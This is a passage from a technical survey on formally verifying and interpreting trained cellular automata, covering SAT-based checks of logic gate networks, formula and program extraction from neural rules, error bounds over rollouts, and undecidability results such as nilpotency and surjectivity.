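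Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a solver to check logic gate networks that classify people from data such as income and credit records. They asked whether two people who differ only in gender or ethnicity could ever receive different labels when the network's confidence for one of them is above a threshold. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The solver settled all of them within eight hours, except for most of the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. On one dataset, enlarging the output layer slowed the solver far more than enlarging the earlier layers did. Their method, which compares two copies of a network, would also suit a cellular automaton, where just one of the copies could contain a faulty cell.

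### Checking several steps

Several steps can be checked at once by unrolling the circuit, which means joining copies of it so that the outputs of one step are the inputs of the next. A cell's state after one step depends on a 3×3 block of starting cells, after two steps on a 5×5 block, and after T steps on a block of (2T + 1)² cells. Computing that state takes 1 + 9 + 25 + … + (2T − 1)² copies of the circuit, or T(4T² − 1)/3. For T = 20, that is 1,681 starting cells and 10,660 copies.

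The checkerboard's grid is only 16×16, so unrolling all of it for 20 steps takes just 5,120 copies of the circuit, or 25,600 gates after pruning. The starting configuration has 2,048 bits. If a solver could finish this query, it would establish whether the pattern appears by step 20 from every possible start, while Miotti and colleagues tried only random ones. The lizard's original task has a single starting configuration and no randomness, so one run of the hardened circuit proves the outcome without a solver.

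Asynchronous updating adds a free bit for each cell at each step, which determines whether that cell updates. The claim then needs careful wording, because a solver can pick a sequence in which some cell never updates, and no rule can complete a pattern from random bits in that case.

Bagnoli, Dridi and Fatès (2025), in *Regional Controllability of Cellular Automata as a SAT Problem*, unrolled the elementary rules into eight clauses per cell and step, one for each row of the rule table. They asked whether controlling only the two cells at the ends of a region is enough to steer the cells inside from one configuration to another. For rule 30, the solver found end values that turn 010001 into 101010 in seven steps. Some number of steps was certain to work, because flipping the left neighbour in rule 30 always flips the result, and earlier proofs show that any rule with this property can be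 steered between any two configurations.

Solvers can also work backwards. An n-step predecessor of a pattern is a larger pattern, extending n cells further on every side, that turns into it after n steps. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, report that general constraint solvers and their own specialised programs often failed to find even a one-step predecessor in Life. SAT solvers found these easily, and found some predecessors several steps back, but could not finish a search through repeating patterns of 6×6 cells. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, proved that recognising patterns with no one-step predecessor is coNP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also solve a huge class of problems quickly, and nobody knows how to do that, so even a question about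 a single step of a rule with only 512 rows can be too hard in the worst case.

Sometimes, though, checking one step is enough to know all the others. In 2022, Salo and Törmä found a block of 6×3 cells that, repeated across the whole plane, has no predecessor except itself, so its only predecessor any number of steps back is also itself. For a trained rule, the argument is useful in the forward direction. If applying the circuit once to a finished pattern, including its hidden bits, changes nothing, the pattern will last forever. This also holds under asynchronous updating, because no cell would change when updated.

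Good results over the trained number of steps don't guarantee this. *NCPU* reports tests of ordinary NCAs that add binary numbers, with the answers read at step 128, the longest rollout used in training. Eleven of 13 four-bit adders added all 256 input pairs correctly, and two eight-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of 65,536 pairs. Four of the models then ran to 1,024 steps, and in three of them only 2% to 69% of answers were still correct by step 256. The tests covered every input but not every sequence of random updates, so even the perfect scores are strong evidence rather than proof.

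### Gate counts and readability

Miotti and colleagues suggest that circuit size matches the complexity of the pattern, since the checkerboard took 22 active gates, the stripes 465 and the lizard 577. Three patterns are too few to show this, and the networks also differed in size. In the circuits for Life, the lizard and the stripes, 10% to 14% of the listed gates were active, so the counts may depend as much on the size of the network as on the pattern. The counts are also upper limits on the number of gates that matter, since 17 of the checkerboard's 22 had no effect on the output. There is no similarly pruned count for the other circuits.

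The trained circuit for Life has 336 active gates, but 26 gates can compute the same 512-row truth table. Adding three bits takes five gates and adding two bits takes two. Three additions of three bits and one of two bits therefore take 17 gates, and they reduce the eight neighbours to a single bit u worth one and four bits worth two each. The cell will be alive if and only if exactly one of those four bits is 1 and at least one of u and the cell's current state is 1. Testing this takes nine more gates.

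The training method also affects the count. When Yousefi and colleagues added noise to the training of their image classifiers, the unused gates disappeared altogether. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes a common practice of biasing gates towards passing on an input unchanged, which helps the training signal get through many layers. Gates that training hardly changes may then remain pass-through gates, which a count of active gates leaves out. A fair test would train one architecture on many patterns, from several random seeds, and simplify every circuit before counting.

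Such a test may take a lot of work, because Miotti and colleagues report that training has significant numerical instabilities and needs extensive tuning. The circuit's depth is one likely reason. In the checkerboard experiment, a signal passes through 19 layers of gates per step, or 380 over 20 steps, before training compares the result with the target. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), stacking softened gates weakens the training signal.

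Miotti and colleagues also present their work as a step towards interpretable systems. A person can read a circuit of five gates, but being able to inspect the lizard's 577 gates doesn't by itself explain how the cells form the tail in the right place. The circuit also takes more bits to describe than the picture does. Choosing one of 16 gates takes four bits, so 577 choices take 2,308 bits before counting the wiring, while a black-and-white picture of 20×20 cells takes 400. However, the circuit also has to grow the picture using only local information. For circuits of this size, being able to check specific claims with a solver is a firmer advantage than being able to read the gates.

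In *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation*, Wu, Zhai and Zhang (2025) later adapted DiffLogic CA to compare cities' road networks. They objected that it is mainly for regular grids, limits values to between 0 and 1, and makes arithmetic hard to express. They replaced the logic gates with operations such as addition, subtraction, maximum and minimum. Each operation is easy to read on its own, but the states are real numbers again, so there is no finite rule table and an ordinary SAT solver can't be applied directly.

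The survey *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) discusses DiffLogic CA alongside work in which the gates themselves are the cells. In *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) trained a network that runs at every gate of a circuit and rewrites that gate's truth table, using messages from the gates connected to it. With the wiring fixed, it built a circuit that reversed 12 bits perfectly. Its circuits for adding and multiplying six-bit numbers got 96% and 84% of the output bits right. It can also repair circuits after faults. The researchers note that the finished circuits can be formally verified. With 12 input bits, one can simply test all 4,096 cases. The network that rewrites the circuits, however, is an ordinary neural network with 64 hidden numbers per gate. A repair can produce a different circuit, and a proof about the old one doesn't carry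 over, so the new one has to be checked too.

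## Extracting formulas from a rule already trained as a network

Most trained automata are networks with real-valued weights, and retraining one as a logic circuit would produce a different rule. Reading the existing rule requires distilling it, which means replacing the network with a simpler object, such as a formula or program, that computes the same or nearly the same function.

The best method depends on the network and on how closely the formulas have to match it. Some small networks translate exactly into logic. If a network's hidden states fall into a few tight clusters, one can replace the states with bits or whole numbers and search for a short program. If neither method is practical, one can fit approximate formulas to parts of the network, but then the size of the error matters a great deal.

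### Exact formulas in many-valued logic

The first layer of a growing NCA consists of ReLU units, which output ρ(t) = max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Cellular Automata, Many-Valued Logic, and Deep Neural Networks*, show how such units correspond to logic. They start with rule 30, the elementary rule with this table:

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
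|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let x be the left neighbour, y the cell itself and z the right neighbour. Three terms cover the four rows that end in 1:

(x AND NOT y AND NOT z) OR (NOT x AND z) OR (NOT x AND y).

The first term covers 100, the second covers 011 and 001, and the third covers 011 and 010.

For inputs of 0 and 1, simple arithmetic can replace each operation. NOT a becomes 1 − a. An AND of n inputs becomes ρ(sum − (n − 1)), and an OR becomes ρ(sum) − ρ(sum − 1), which caps the sum at 1. Substituting these into the formula gives a network of five units:

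h₁ = ρ(x − y − z), h₂ = ρ(z − x), h₃ = ρ(y − x),

next state = ρ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − ρ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1).

For the neighbourhood 011, h₁ is 0 and the other two are 1, so the next state is 2 − 1 = 1, as in the table.

Neither the formula nor the network is unique. Writing one term for each row that ends in 1 gives a formula with four terms, and adding "OR (z AND NOT z)" to any formula does not change its output. One can also lengthen the network with layers that copy their input, since ρ(v) − ρ(−v) = v. A quite different network, with t = 2x + y + z and the four units in ρ(t) − ρ(t − 1) − ρ(t − 2) + ρ(t − 3), also reproduces all eight rows.

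These two networks are certain to agree only when every input is 0 or 1. For x = ½ and y = z = 0, the five-unit network returns ½ and the four-unit network returns 1. The difference never matters in a binary automaton, but with continuous states the two networks are different rules. A formula that matches a network on a few chosen values therefore may not match it between those values.

For a binary rule one can simply run every neighbourhood through the network and turn the resulting table into a formula. For cells with more states, Zhang and Bölcskei space the states evenly from 0 to 1 and use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Its operations are

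a ⊕ b = min(1, a + b), a ⊙ b = max(0, a + b − 1), ¬a = 1 − a.

When inputs are 0 or 1, these operations are OR, AND and NOT. By McNaughton's theorem, a function whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1 has a formula in this logic exactly when it is continuous and made of linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. ReLU networks with whole-number weights compute such functions if their outputs stay between 0 and 1. Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights, so in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) add multiplication by constants to the logic to cover real-valued weights.

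Their extraction method has three steps.

1. Replace each ReLU unit by units σ that cap their output at 1 as well as at 0. A unit whose output can reach 3 becomes σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2).
2. Translate each capped unit by removing its inputs bit by bit. If x has a positive whole-number weight in the sum f, let f′ = f − x. Then σ(f) = (σ(f′) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f′ + 1).
3. Substitute the formulas for each layer into those for the next.

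For h₁ in the rule 30 network, f is x − y − z and f′ is −y − z. Since f′ is never positive, σ(f′) = 0. The other term, σ(f′ + 1), equals ¬(y ⊕ z). The result is x ⊙ ¬(y ⊕ z), the first term of the original formula.

An exact formula may still be too long to read. With whole-number weights whose absolute values add up to m, the formula for one unit can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 variables, counting repeats. A first-layer unit in a growing NCA has 48 inputs, so even if every weight were 1 or −1, the limit would be about 281 trillion variables. Some units are much simpler (a capped sum of 48 inputs needs only 48 variables), but training isn't guaranteed to produce them.

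Repeated updates lengthen the formula further. For example, suppose a single cell's next state is 2x when its current state x is between 0 and 1/2, and 2 − 2x when x is between 1/2 and 1. One step has the formula (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), which contains x four times. Substituting the formula into itself gives 4ᵀ occurrences after T steps, or more than a million after ten. Expressing the same ten steps as a network with one hidden layer would make the extracted formula far longer. It is better to extract the formula for one update and apply it repeatedly.

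In tests on random formulas of 4 to 14 variables, Zhang and Bölcskei recovered formulas of almost the original length from deep networks. But they had built those networks from the formulas, so the tests don't show that training produces equally tidy structure.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) later proved, in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, that barring some degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic turn one network's formula into the other's. In one of their examples, the axioms reduce (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)) to x ⊙ y because the second part is always zero, so one can delete that branch of the network. The theorem guarantees a finite derivation, but finding one may be hard.

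Even this complete account treats some rules that draw identical pictures as different, because it compares networks with the same inputs and outputs, and mixing an NCA's hidden channels changes both. The network inside a growing NCA is piecewise linear, so each of its 16 outputs has an exact formula once the channels are bounded and rescaled. But the alive mask has to remain a separate condition, because it can make a cell's channels jump to zero when alpha crosses 0.1, and formulas in this logic are continuous. Some newer designs don't fit at all. For example, Spitznagel and Keuper's software library lets cells perceive their neighbours through attention, which is not piecewise linear because it multiplies quantities computed from the cells.

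### Programs from clustered states

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) addressed the mixing of hidden states directly with MIPS, an automated method that turns recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next, much as a cell carries its channels.

1. It searches for a small network that performs the task with perfect accuracy.
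2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible, then rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It collects hidden states from many runs and looks for tight clusters, which it labels with bits, or for a regular lattice, which it labels with whole numbers.
4. It tabulates the next state and the output for each combination of state and input.
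5. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

Changing coordinates can make the extracted program much simpler. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, it produced one that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, enough to encode two bits. MIPS identified one bit as the current digit of the answer and the other as the carry. At each position, the extracted program computes the digit as the XOR of the two input bits and the old carry, and carries a 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that this program adds any binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only if its hidden states stay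 close to the four clusters on longer inputs.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. The researchers had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the failures came from extraction. Fourteen of the solved tasks only repeat or add up numbers from the list, and MIPS solved 18 of the other 48. It handled addition in base 2, for example, but not in bases 3 to 7.

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity blurred the states, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no short formula fitted the whole table. A person can sometimes still see the intended rule in such a table. In other networks, including those that output the most frequent number so far, the hidden state held a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to label.

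The second problem is probably common in growing NCAs, whose hidden channels keep fluctuating after the picture has formed. Before trying this method, it helps to collect cell states from many rollouts and check whether they cluster. Rounding states that don't cluster gives a new rule, which needs its own tests.

Size is also a problem. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters, which means 24 assignments for two bits but about 21 trillion for four. With four bits per cell, a table over even a 3×3 neighbourhood would have 2³⁶ rows, or about 69 billion.

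### Approximate formulas from symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs, without fixing the formula's shape in advance. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes software that applies it to any chosen part of a network. The software records that part's inputs and outputs, then runs an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters promising formulas and swaps pieces between them. It returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity, measured by counting operations, variables and constants.

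To help choose from this list, the software scores each formula by the drop in the natural logarithm of the error from the next simpler formula, divided by the added complexity. Suppose the best formula of size 5 has an error of 0.1, the best of size 7 has 0.01, and the best of size 15 has 0.008. The formula of size 7 scores 1.15 and the formula of size 15 scores 0.03, so the software would choose the formula of size 7.

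Choosing a formula by its score can miss a better explanation. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the arithmetic of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the list of candidates, but a stranger one scored better. The formula chosen for multiplication contained the sine of one of the numbers. The researchers read such terms as signs of systematic errors, but a sine that fits those errors is weak evidence that the model computes sines. It therefore helps to look at the whole list when using this method.

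The search also becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows, and a growing NCA's network has 48. Compressing the channels first could reduce that number. Sato and colleagues estimated that the cell states of mature automata occupy only about 3 to 6 dimensions, and six dimensions with three filters would give 18 inputs. But when Tan and colleagues replaced layers of a language model with formulas, most of the loss in performance came from compressing the layers' inputs and outputs. Compression may also discard directions that hardly vary in a mature lizard but matter while it grows.

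### How small errors grow over a rollout

A formula can fit every recorded step closely and still fail as a replacement for the rule, because small errors can build up over a rollout, as they can when a softened circuit is hardened. The Lipschitz constant measures how much one update can amplify an error. Let ‖c − c′‖ be the largest difference between two configurations in any channel of any cell. The Lipschitz constant L of the global map Φ is the smallest number for which

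‖Φ(c) − Φ(c′)‖ ≤ L‖c − c′‖ for all configurations c and c′.

Let Ψ be the global map of the distilled rule, and suppose that applying Ψ and Φ once to the same configuration never gives results more than e apart. Start both maps from the same configuration and let dₜ be the distance between their results after t steps.

1. At the start, d₀ = 0.
2. In the next step, Φ would turn the existing distance dₜ into at most L·dₜ. Using Ψ on the distilled copy adds at most e, so dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + e.
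3. Therefore d₁ ≤ e, d₂ ≤ e + Le, and after T steps d_T ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).
4. Adding up the series gives d_T ≤ e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1) if L is not 1, and d_T ≤ eT if it is.

With a one-step error of 0.001, the bound after 100 steps is 0.01 for L = 0.9, 0.1 for L = 1, and about 138 for L = 1.1. The same formula could be nearly perfect for one rule and useless for another, and you couldn't tell which from its one-step error.

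With a worst-case bound of 138, the one-step error gives no useful guarantee, though the copy's actual error may be smaller. An automaton trained to repair damage may also correct small errors if the formula has preserved the repair behaviour.

Random masking rules out L below 1 for a single step, because a cell that skips its update keeps whatever error it has. Errors can still shrink over several updates, so measuring e and L over blocks of, say, ten steps is more informative. The alive mask is harder to handle because two almost identical configurations can have alpha values on opposite sides of 0.1, and one update can then kill a cell in just one of them. No finite L covers such a jump, so the bound applies only while the error is too small to change the result of any cell's alive test.

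The number e must also be the largest error, but symbolic regression usually reports an average. A copy of Life could be wrong in only one of its 512 rows, the one in which all nine cells are dead. It would get 99.8% of the rows right, but every large empty area would come alive at the next step.

The derivation uses the error at configurations that the distilled rule reaches, but the recorded data usually come from the original network. Using those data requires swapping Φ and Ψ in the argument, so L becomes the Lipschitz constant of the formula. This constant can be very large even when the network is well behaved, for example if the formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero.

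Tan and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations in which small errors grow exponentially. They trained a network on one trajectory and distilled it into equations. The network was the most accurate on the training trajectory, but the distilled equations had much lower error over 200 trajectories from random starts. They suggest that the network had overfitted. The lower error helps someone who wants to know the Lorenz equations, but it came from behaving differently from the network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to predict that network.

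A distilled rule therefore has to match the original over whole rollouts as well as single steps. The two rules should start from the same configurations and use the same random masks, and the test should include any damage, larger grids or longer runs the formula is meant to cover. Exact agreement is not always necessary. The distilled Lorenz equations, for example, did not match the true ones but still traced the system's characteristic two-lobed shape.

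### Trained automata as equations

Published attempts to turn a trained NCA into equations are rare, and none seems to cover a growing automaton with hidden channels. Dwivedi, da Silva Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Emergent Dynamics in Reaction-Diffusion Systems*, came closest. They simulated two substances, u and v, that react and spread:

du/dt = u − u³ + k − v + a∇²u,

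τ dv/dt = u − v + b∇²v.

Here k, a, b and τ are constants, and ∇², the Laplacian, measures how much the average value around a point differs from the value at that point. The researchers trained a small network as the local rule of an automaton whose cells each hold u and v and have four neighbours. They then ran SINDy, a method that builds equations from as few terms as possible, on the automaton's output. They report that the learned automaton predicted the patterns with 74% accuracy and that they recovered the form and constants of the equations.

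This problem was easier than reading a growing NCA because SINDy's list of candidate terms, made up of polynomials and a Laplacian, already contained every term in the true equations, and the cells had no hidden channels. Mixing channels can make a short equation longer. If the cells stored p = u + v and q = u − v, the single term u³ would become (p³ + 3p²q + 3pq² + q³)/8, and a search for equations with few terms might miss it.

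The growing NCA's filters can't measure the Laplacian of a hidden channel, so the automaton can't diffuse that channel in a single update. Adding the same amount to the channel in all eight neighbours changes the Laplacian but not what the cell computes. The automaton could diffuse the channel in two updates, by storing its slopes in other channels and then measuring how those slopes change. An equation fitted to single updates would need to include those other channels as variables.

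Going from equations to an automaton is easier than the reverse. *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) points out that a suitable cellular automaton can approximate any partial differential equation, and describes NCAs trained to reproduce patterns from a reaction-diffusion model. But a trained NCA need not correspond to any short equation.

Even when short equations exist, the data may not determine all their terms. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Biological 2D+t Reaction-Diffusion Systems* (2026) describes training networks on microscope data from cell populations and then applying symbolic regression. The method identified growth more reliably than diffusion, because growth dominated and the crowded plates left the cells little room to spread. Similarly, recordings of an NCA growing undisturbed may contain little information about the terms that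 control repair, so the data for distillation should also include damaged grids.

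## Recognising questions that no general method can answer

Someone who has extracted an exact circuit from a trained rule and understands every gate can compute any update. By repeating updates, they can follow a finite grid for as long as they have time. They may still be unable to say whether a pattern will ever die out. Over all rules and patterns, that question is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers every case correctly.

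The word "undecidable" applies only to classes of questions with infinitely many cases. For a single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

### From the halting problem to a row of cells

The classic undecidable question is whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. The mathematician Jarkko Kari presents Alan Turing's proof in lecture notes from 2026, also titled *Cellular Automata*. Suppose a program called Halt could always predict this correctly. One could then write another program, Diag, which takes the text of a program A and uses Halt to predict whether A stops when given its own text. If Halt predicts that A stops, Diag loops forever, and if Halt predicts that A doesn't stop, Diag stops. When Diag is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if Halt predicts that it stops,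 and stops if Halt predicts that it doesn't. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

A cellular automaton has this problem too if it can imitate a computer. The standard simple model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time, replaces it, changes its own internal state and moves one place. Kari's construction stores one tape symbol in each cell, and the cell under the head also stores the head's state. A cell changes only when the head is on it or moving onto it, so the rule depends only on a cell and its immediate neighbours. One of Kari's example machines has four internal states and two symbols, so each cell has (4 + 1) × 2 = 10 states and the rule table has 1,000 rows.

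With a small addition to the rule, the head sends a signal in each direction when it reaches its accepting state, erasing everything in the signals' paths. The pattern then dies out exactly when the machine accepts its input. If the machine is universal, meaning it can run any program written on its tape, no algorithm can always tell from the starting pattern whether the pattern will die out, even for this one fixed rule.

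Life is universal too. Gliders and gaps in a stream of gliders can represent 1s and 0s, and collisions between streams can act as logic gates. Kari credits Conway with showing that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary finite pattern in Life eventually dies out. The 1982 proof was only a sketch, but a later, detailed construction shows that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern ever produces one particular pattern.

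Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that rule 110 is universal, as Wolfram had conjectured in 1985, even though nobody designed the rule to compute. To compute, it needs an elaborate starting row, with building blocks that Wolfram Science describes as more than 3,000 cells wide each and repeating patterns that fill the row on both sides. Universality therefore doesn't mean that every start is hard to predict, since a row of zeros, for example, stays a row of zeros.

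Running a pattern can show that it dies out, but cannot in general show that it survives forever. A time limit would settle the question only if we knew how long to wait. Among two-symbol Turing machines that eventually halt on a blank tape, the longest run takes 6 moves with two working states, 21 with three, 107 with four and 47,176,870 with five. With six, the number of moves has too many digits to write out. No algorithm can compute an upper limit on these numbers for every number of states, because running each machine up to its limit would solve the halting problem.

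### Whether every start dies out

The simplest question about all starts is whether a rule is nilpotent, meaning that every start ends in the same uniform configuration. If it is, some fixed number of steps is enough for all starts. Kari proved that nilpotency is undecidable, even though nobody can hide a program in a special start when the question covers all of them.

The proof uses Wang tiles, which are square tiles with coloured edges that must be placed without rotation so that touching edges match. Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can tell, for every finite set of tile designs, whether copies of them can cover the plane. A row of tiles can represent a Turing machine's tape at one moment, and the row above it can represent the tape at the next. If no tile fits after the machine halts, the tiling can continue forever only if the machine runs forever. Berger also had to force any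 tiling to contain such a computation.

Kari turns any set of tiles into a cellular automaton as follows.

1. A cell's state is one of the tiles or an extra state q.
2. A cell keeps its tile if it and its four nearest neighbours all hold tiles and the touching edges match. Otherwise it becomes q.
3. If the tiles can cover the plane, that covering is a configuration that never changes, so the rule is not nilpotent.
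4. If they can't, there is some n for which they can't even cover an n×n square. After one step every n×n square therefore contains a q. Since q spreads to its neighbours, it fills the grid within another 2n steps, so the rule is nilpotent.

An algorithm for deciding nilpotency would therefore solve the tiling problem. Individual cases can still be easy. For example, if the only tile has a red left edge and a blue right edge, no two copies fit side by side, and every cell is q after one step.

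Nilpotency is undecidable even for a single row in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its right neighbour's. The slides *Undecidable problems concerning CA* (2026) prove this using tiles where any two neighbours on a diagonal allow at most one tile between them on the next diagonal. The row of cells holds one diagonal of the tiling, and each update writes the next. If no tile fits, a "killer" state appears and spreads.

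With 30 states, such a rule has a table of only 900 rows. But no algorithm can use the number of states to compute a limit on how long a nilpotent rule may take to die out. A trained rule may therefore be nilpotent even if it is still active after a million steps from every starting configuration tested.

### What can still appear late in a run

Other long-run questions concern the limit set, which contains every configuration that can appear arbitrarily late. Kari's notes derive this set for rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Each step removes a cell from each end of a block of ones, so a gap between two blocks grows by two cells. After t steps, any gap is at least 2t + 1 cells wide, so no configuration with ones on both sides of a gap can appear arbitrarily late. A single block of m ones can, because it comes from a block of m + 2t ones t steps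 earlier. The limit set consists of the row of zeros and the rows with one unbroken run of ones, which may be infinite in one or both directions.

Di Lena and Margara (2009), in *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata*, state Kari's theorem that every nontrivial property of limit sets is undecidable. A property is nontrivial if some automata have it and others don't. So no algorithm can decide in general whether a given pattern can still appear arbitrarily late. Rice's theorem of 1953 is a similar result about what computer programs compute.

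Ignoring unusual starts does not avoid the problem. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proved a similar theorem for the generic limit set, which leaves out behaviour that only atypical starts produce. For rule 128, this set contains only the row of zeros. The proof starts from the halting problem. It takes a rule F whose generic limit set lacks the property, and a state q, unused by F, such that the row containing only q has the property. (If the property is the other way round, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.) For any Turing machine M, the proof then builds an automaton.

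1. Each cell has two layers, with F running on the second.
2. On the first layer, special marker cells in the start send out signals that clear away debris. The markers then divide the row into segments.
3. Each segment runs M on a blank tape, with a time limit that depends on its length.
4. If M halts in any segment, that segment produces q, which spreads over the whole row. A typical start contains segments of every length, so this happens whenever M halts at all.
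5. If M never halts, every segment gives up and erases its first layer, leaving only F.

An algorithm that could detect the property would therefore tell us whether M halts.

Kari's theorem covers which configurations appear late, but some questions about how those configurations change are easier. Di Lena and Margara point out that, for a single row of cells and a fixed n, an algorithm can decide whether any configuration returns to itself after n steps. But they prove that no algorithm can decide whether every configuration in the limit set stays unchanged.

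### Surjectivity

A rule is surjective if every configuration has a predecessor, so that its limit set contains all configurations. For a single row of cells, an algorithm can decide whether a rule is surjective. Di Lena and Margara explain that this doesn't contradict Kari's theorem, because surjectivity depends on the list of states as well as on the limit set. For example, one can add to any surjective rule a state b that acts exactly like an existing state a but that no update produces. The limit set stays the same, but the new rule isn't surjective because configurations containing b have no predecessor.

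If the number of states is fixed at two, surjectivity becomes a property of the limit set. Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, proved that every nontrivial property of the limit set except surjectivity is then still undecidable for a single row of cells.

The test for surjectivity works because a row can be read from left to right. If a rule isn't surjective, some finite pattern has no predecessor. To look for one under an elementary rule, read a pattern one digit at a time and record which pairs of cells could come last in its predecessor so far. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, note that rule 110 never generates 01010. The method confirms this:

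| Digits read | Possible last two cells of the predecessor |
|---|---|
| none | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| 0 | 00, 11 |
| 01 | 01, 10 |
| 010 | 00 |
| 0101 | 01 |
| 01010 | none |

A cell rule is surjective if every pattern has a predecessor, meaning an earlier pattern that the rule turns into it. For a row of two-state cells where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, a computer can test this by reading a pattern from left to right and recording which pairs of adjacent cells a predecessor could end with so far. There are four possible pairs and so only 2⁴ = 16 sets of pairs, which lets the computer check whether any pattern leads to the empty set and therefore has no predecessor. On a square grid, the boundary of a pattern grows with the pattern, so the number of possibilities to record has no limit. Kari proved that no algorithm can decide surjectivity for every rule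 on a square grid.

That proof relies on the Garden of Eden theorem, by which some pattern has no predecessor exactly when two configurations that differ in only finitely many cells have the same successor. Kari gives each cell a bit and two tiles, one of which carries an arrow to a neighbour. Where both tilings are correct, the cell adds that neighbour's bit to its own, modulo 2. Around a closed loop of correct tiles, all zeros and all ones both become all zeros, so two configurations have the same successor. The tiles allow such a loop only if another tiling problem, also undecidable, has a solution.

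No general algorithm can decide whether a rule on a square grid is surjective. The Garden of Eden theorem also makes some cases easy, though. If a deterministic rule repairs a small wound exactly even once, hidden bits included, then two grids that differed in finitely many cells have become identical, and the theorem implies that the rule isn't surjective.

Wolfram writes in *Undecidability in cellular automata* that most questions about a finite number of steps are decidable in one dimension, while in two dimensions even questions about a single step can be undecidable.

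| Question about a rule on an infinite grid | Single row | Square grid |
|---|---|---|
| Does every start end in the same uniform configuration? | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Does every configuration have a predecessor? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Do different configurations always have different successors? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Does any configuration stay unchanged? | Decidable | Undecidable |

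The last row asks whether an unchanging configuration exists at all. Checking a pattern already in hand still takes only one update.

### Finite grids

All these questions are decidable on a finite grid, because a computer could in principle check every configuration. A 16×16 grid with eight bits per cell, like the one used to train the checkerboard circuit, has 2,048 bits, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁸ configurations, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. The growing NCA is also finite when it runs on a real computer. If each of its 16 channels is a 32-bit number, a 72×72 grid holds about 2.65 million bits.

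One common question is reachability, or whether a start ever leads to a given configuration. A simulation can answer it with little memory. It stores only the current grid, the target and a step counter, and stops after 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps, by which time a deterministic rule must have repeated a configuration. But the simulation can take far too long. A row of cells can work as a binary counter, and one with 100 digits needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps to run through all its values, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A finite row can also imitate any Turing machine that stays within a tape of that length, so a method that always answered reachability quickly could also quickly solve every problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

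Running a rule backwards can be hard even for one step. Kapytka (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inverse Cellular Automata via Proof Complexity*, studies rules on square grids of bounded size that never turn two different configurations into the same one, so an inverse automaton can recover the previous configuration. Bruno Durand had already shown that recognising such rules is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Kapytka proved, without any unproved assumption, that some of the inverse automata must be exponentially large.

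Her argument treats an inverse automaton as a proof. She turns a logical formula into a rule that never merges configurations exactly when the formula has no solution. She then chooses a formula stating that k + 1 pigeons fit one-to-one into k holes. This is impossible, but any proof of it that uses only formulas of limited nesting depth must be exponentially long. A small inverse automaton would provide a short proof of this kind, so the inverse cannot be small. A rule that is easy to run forwards may therefore have no usable inverse for reconstructing earlier configurations.

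### Predicting a fixed number of steps

Running the rule always gives the state after T steps, so the question is whether there is a faster way. For a single row in which each cell sees its immediate neighbours, running the rule takes T² updates to find one cell's state after T steps. With enough processors, it takes T rounds, because all the cells can update at once.

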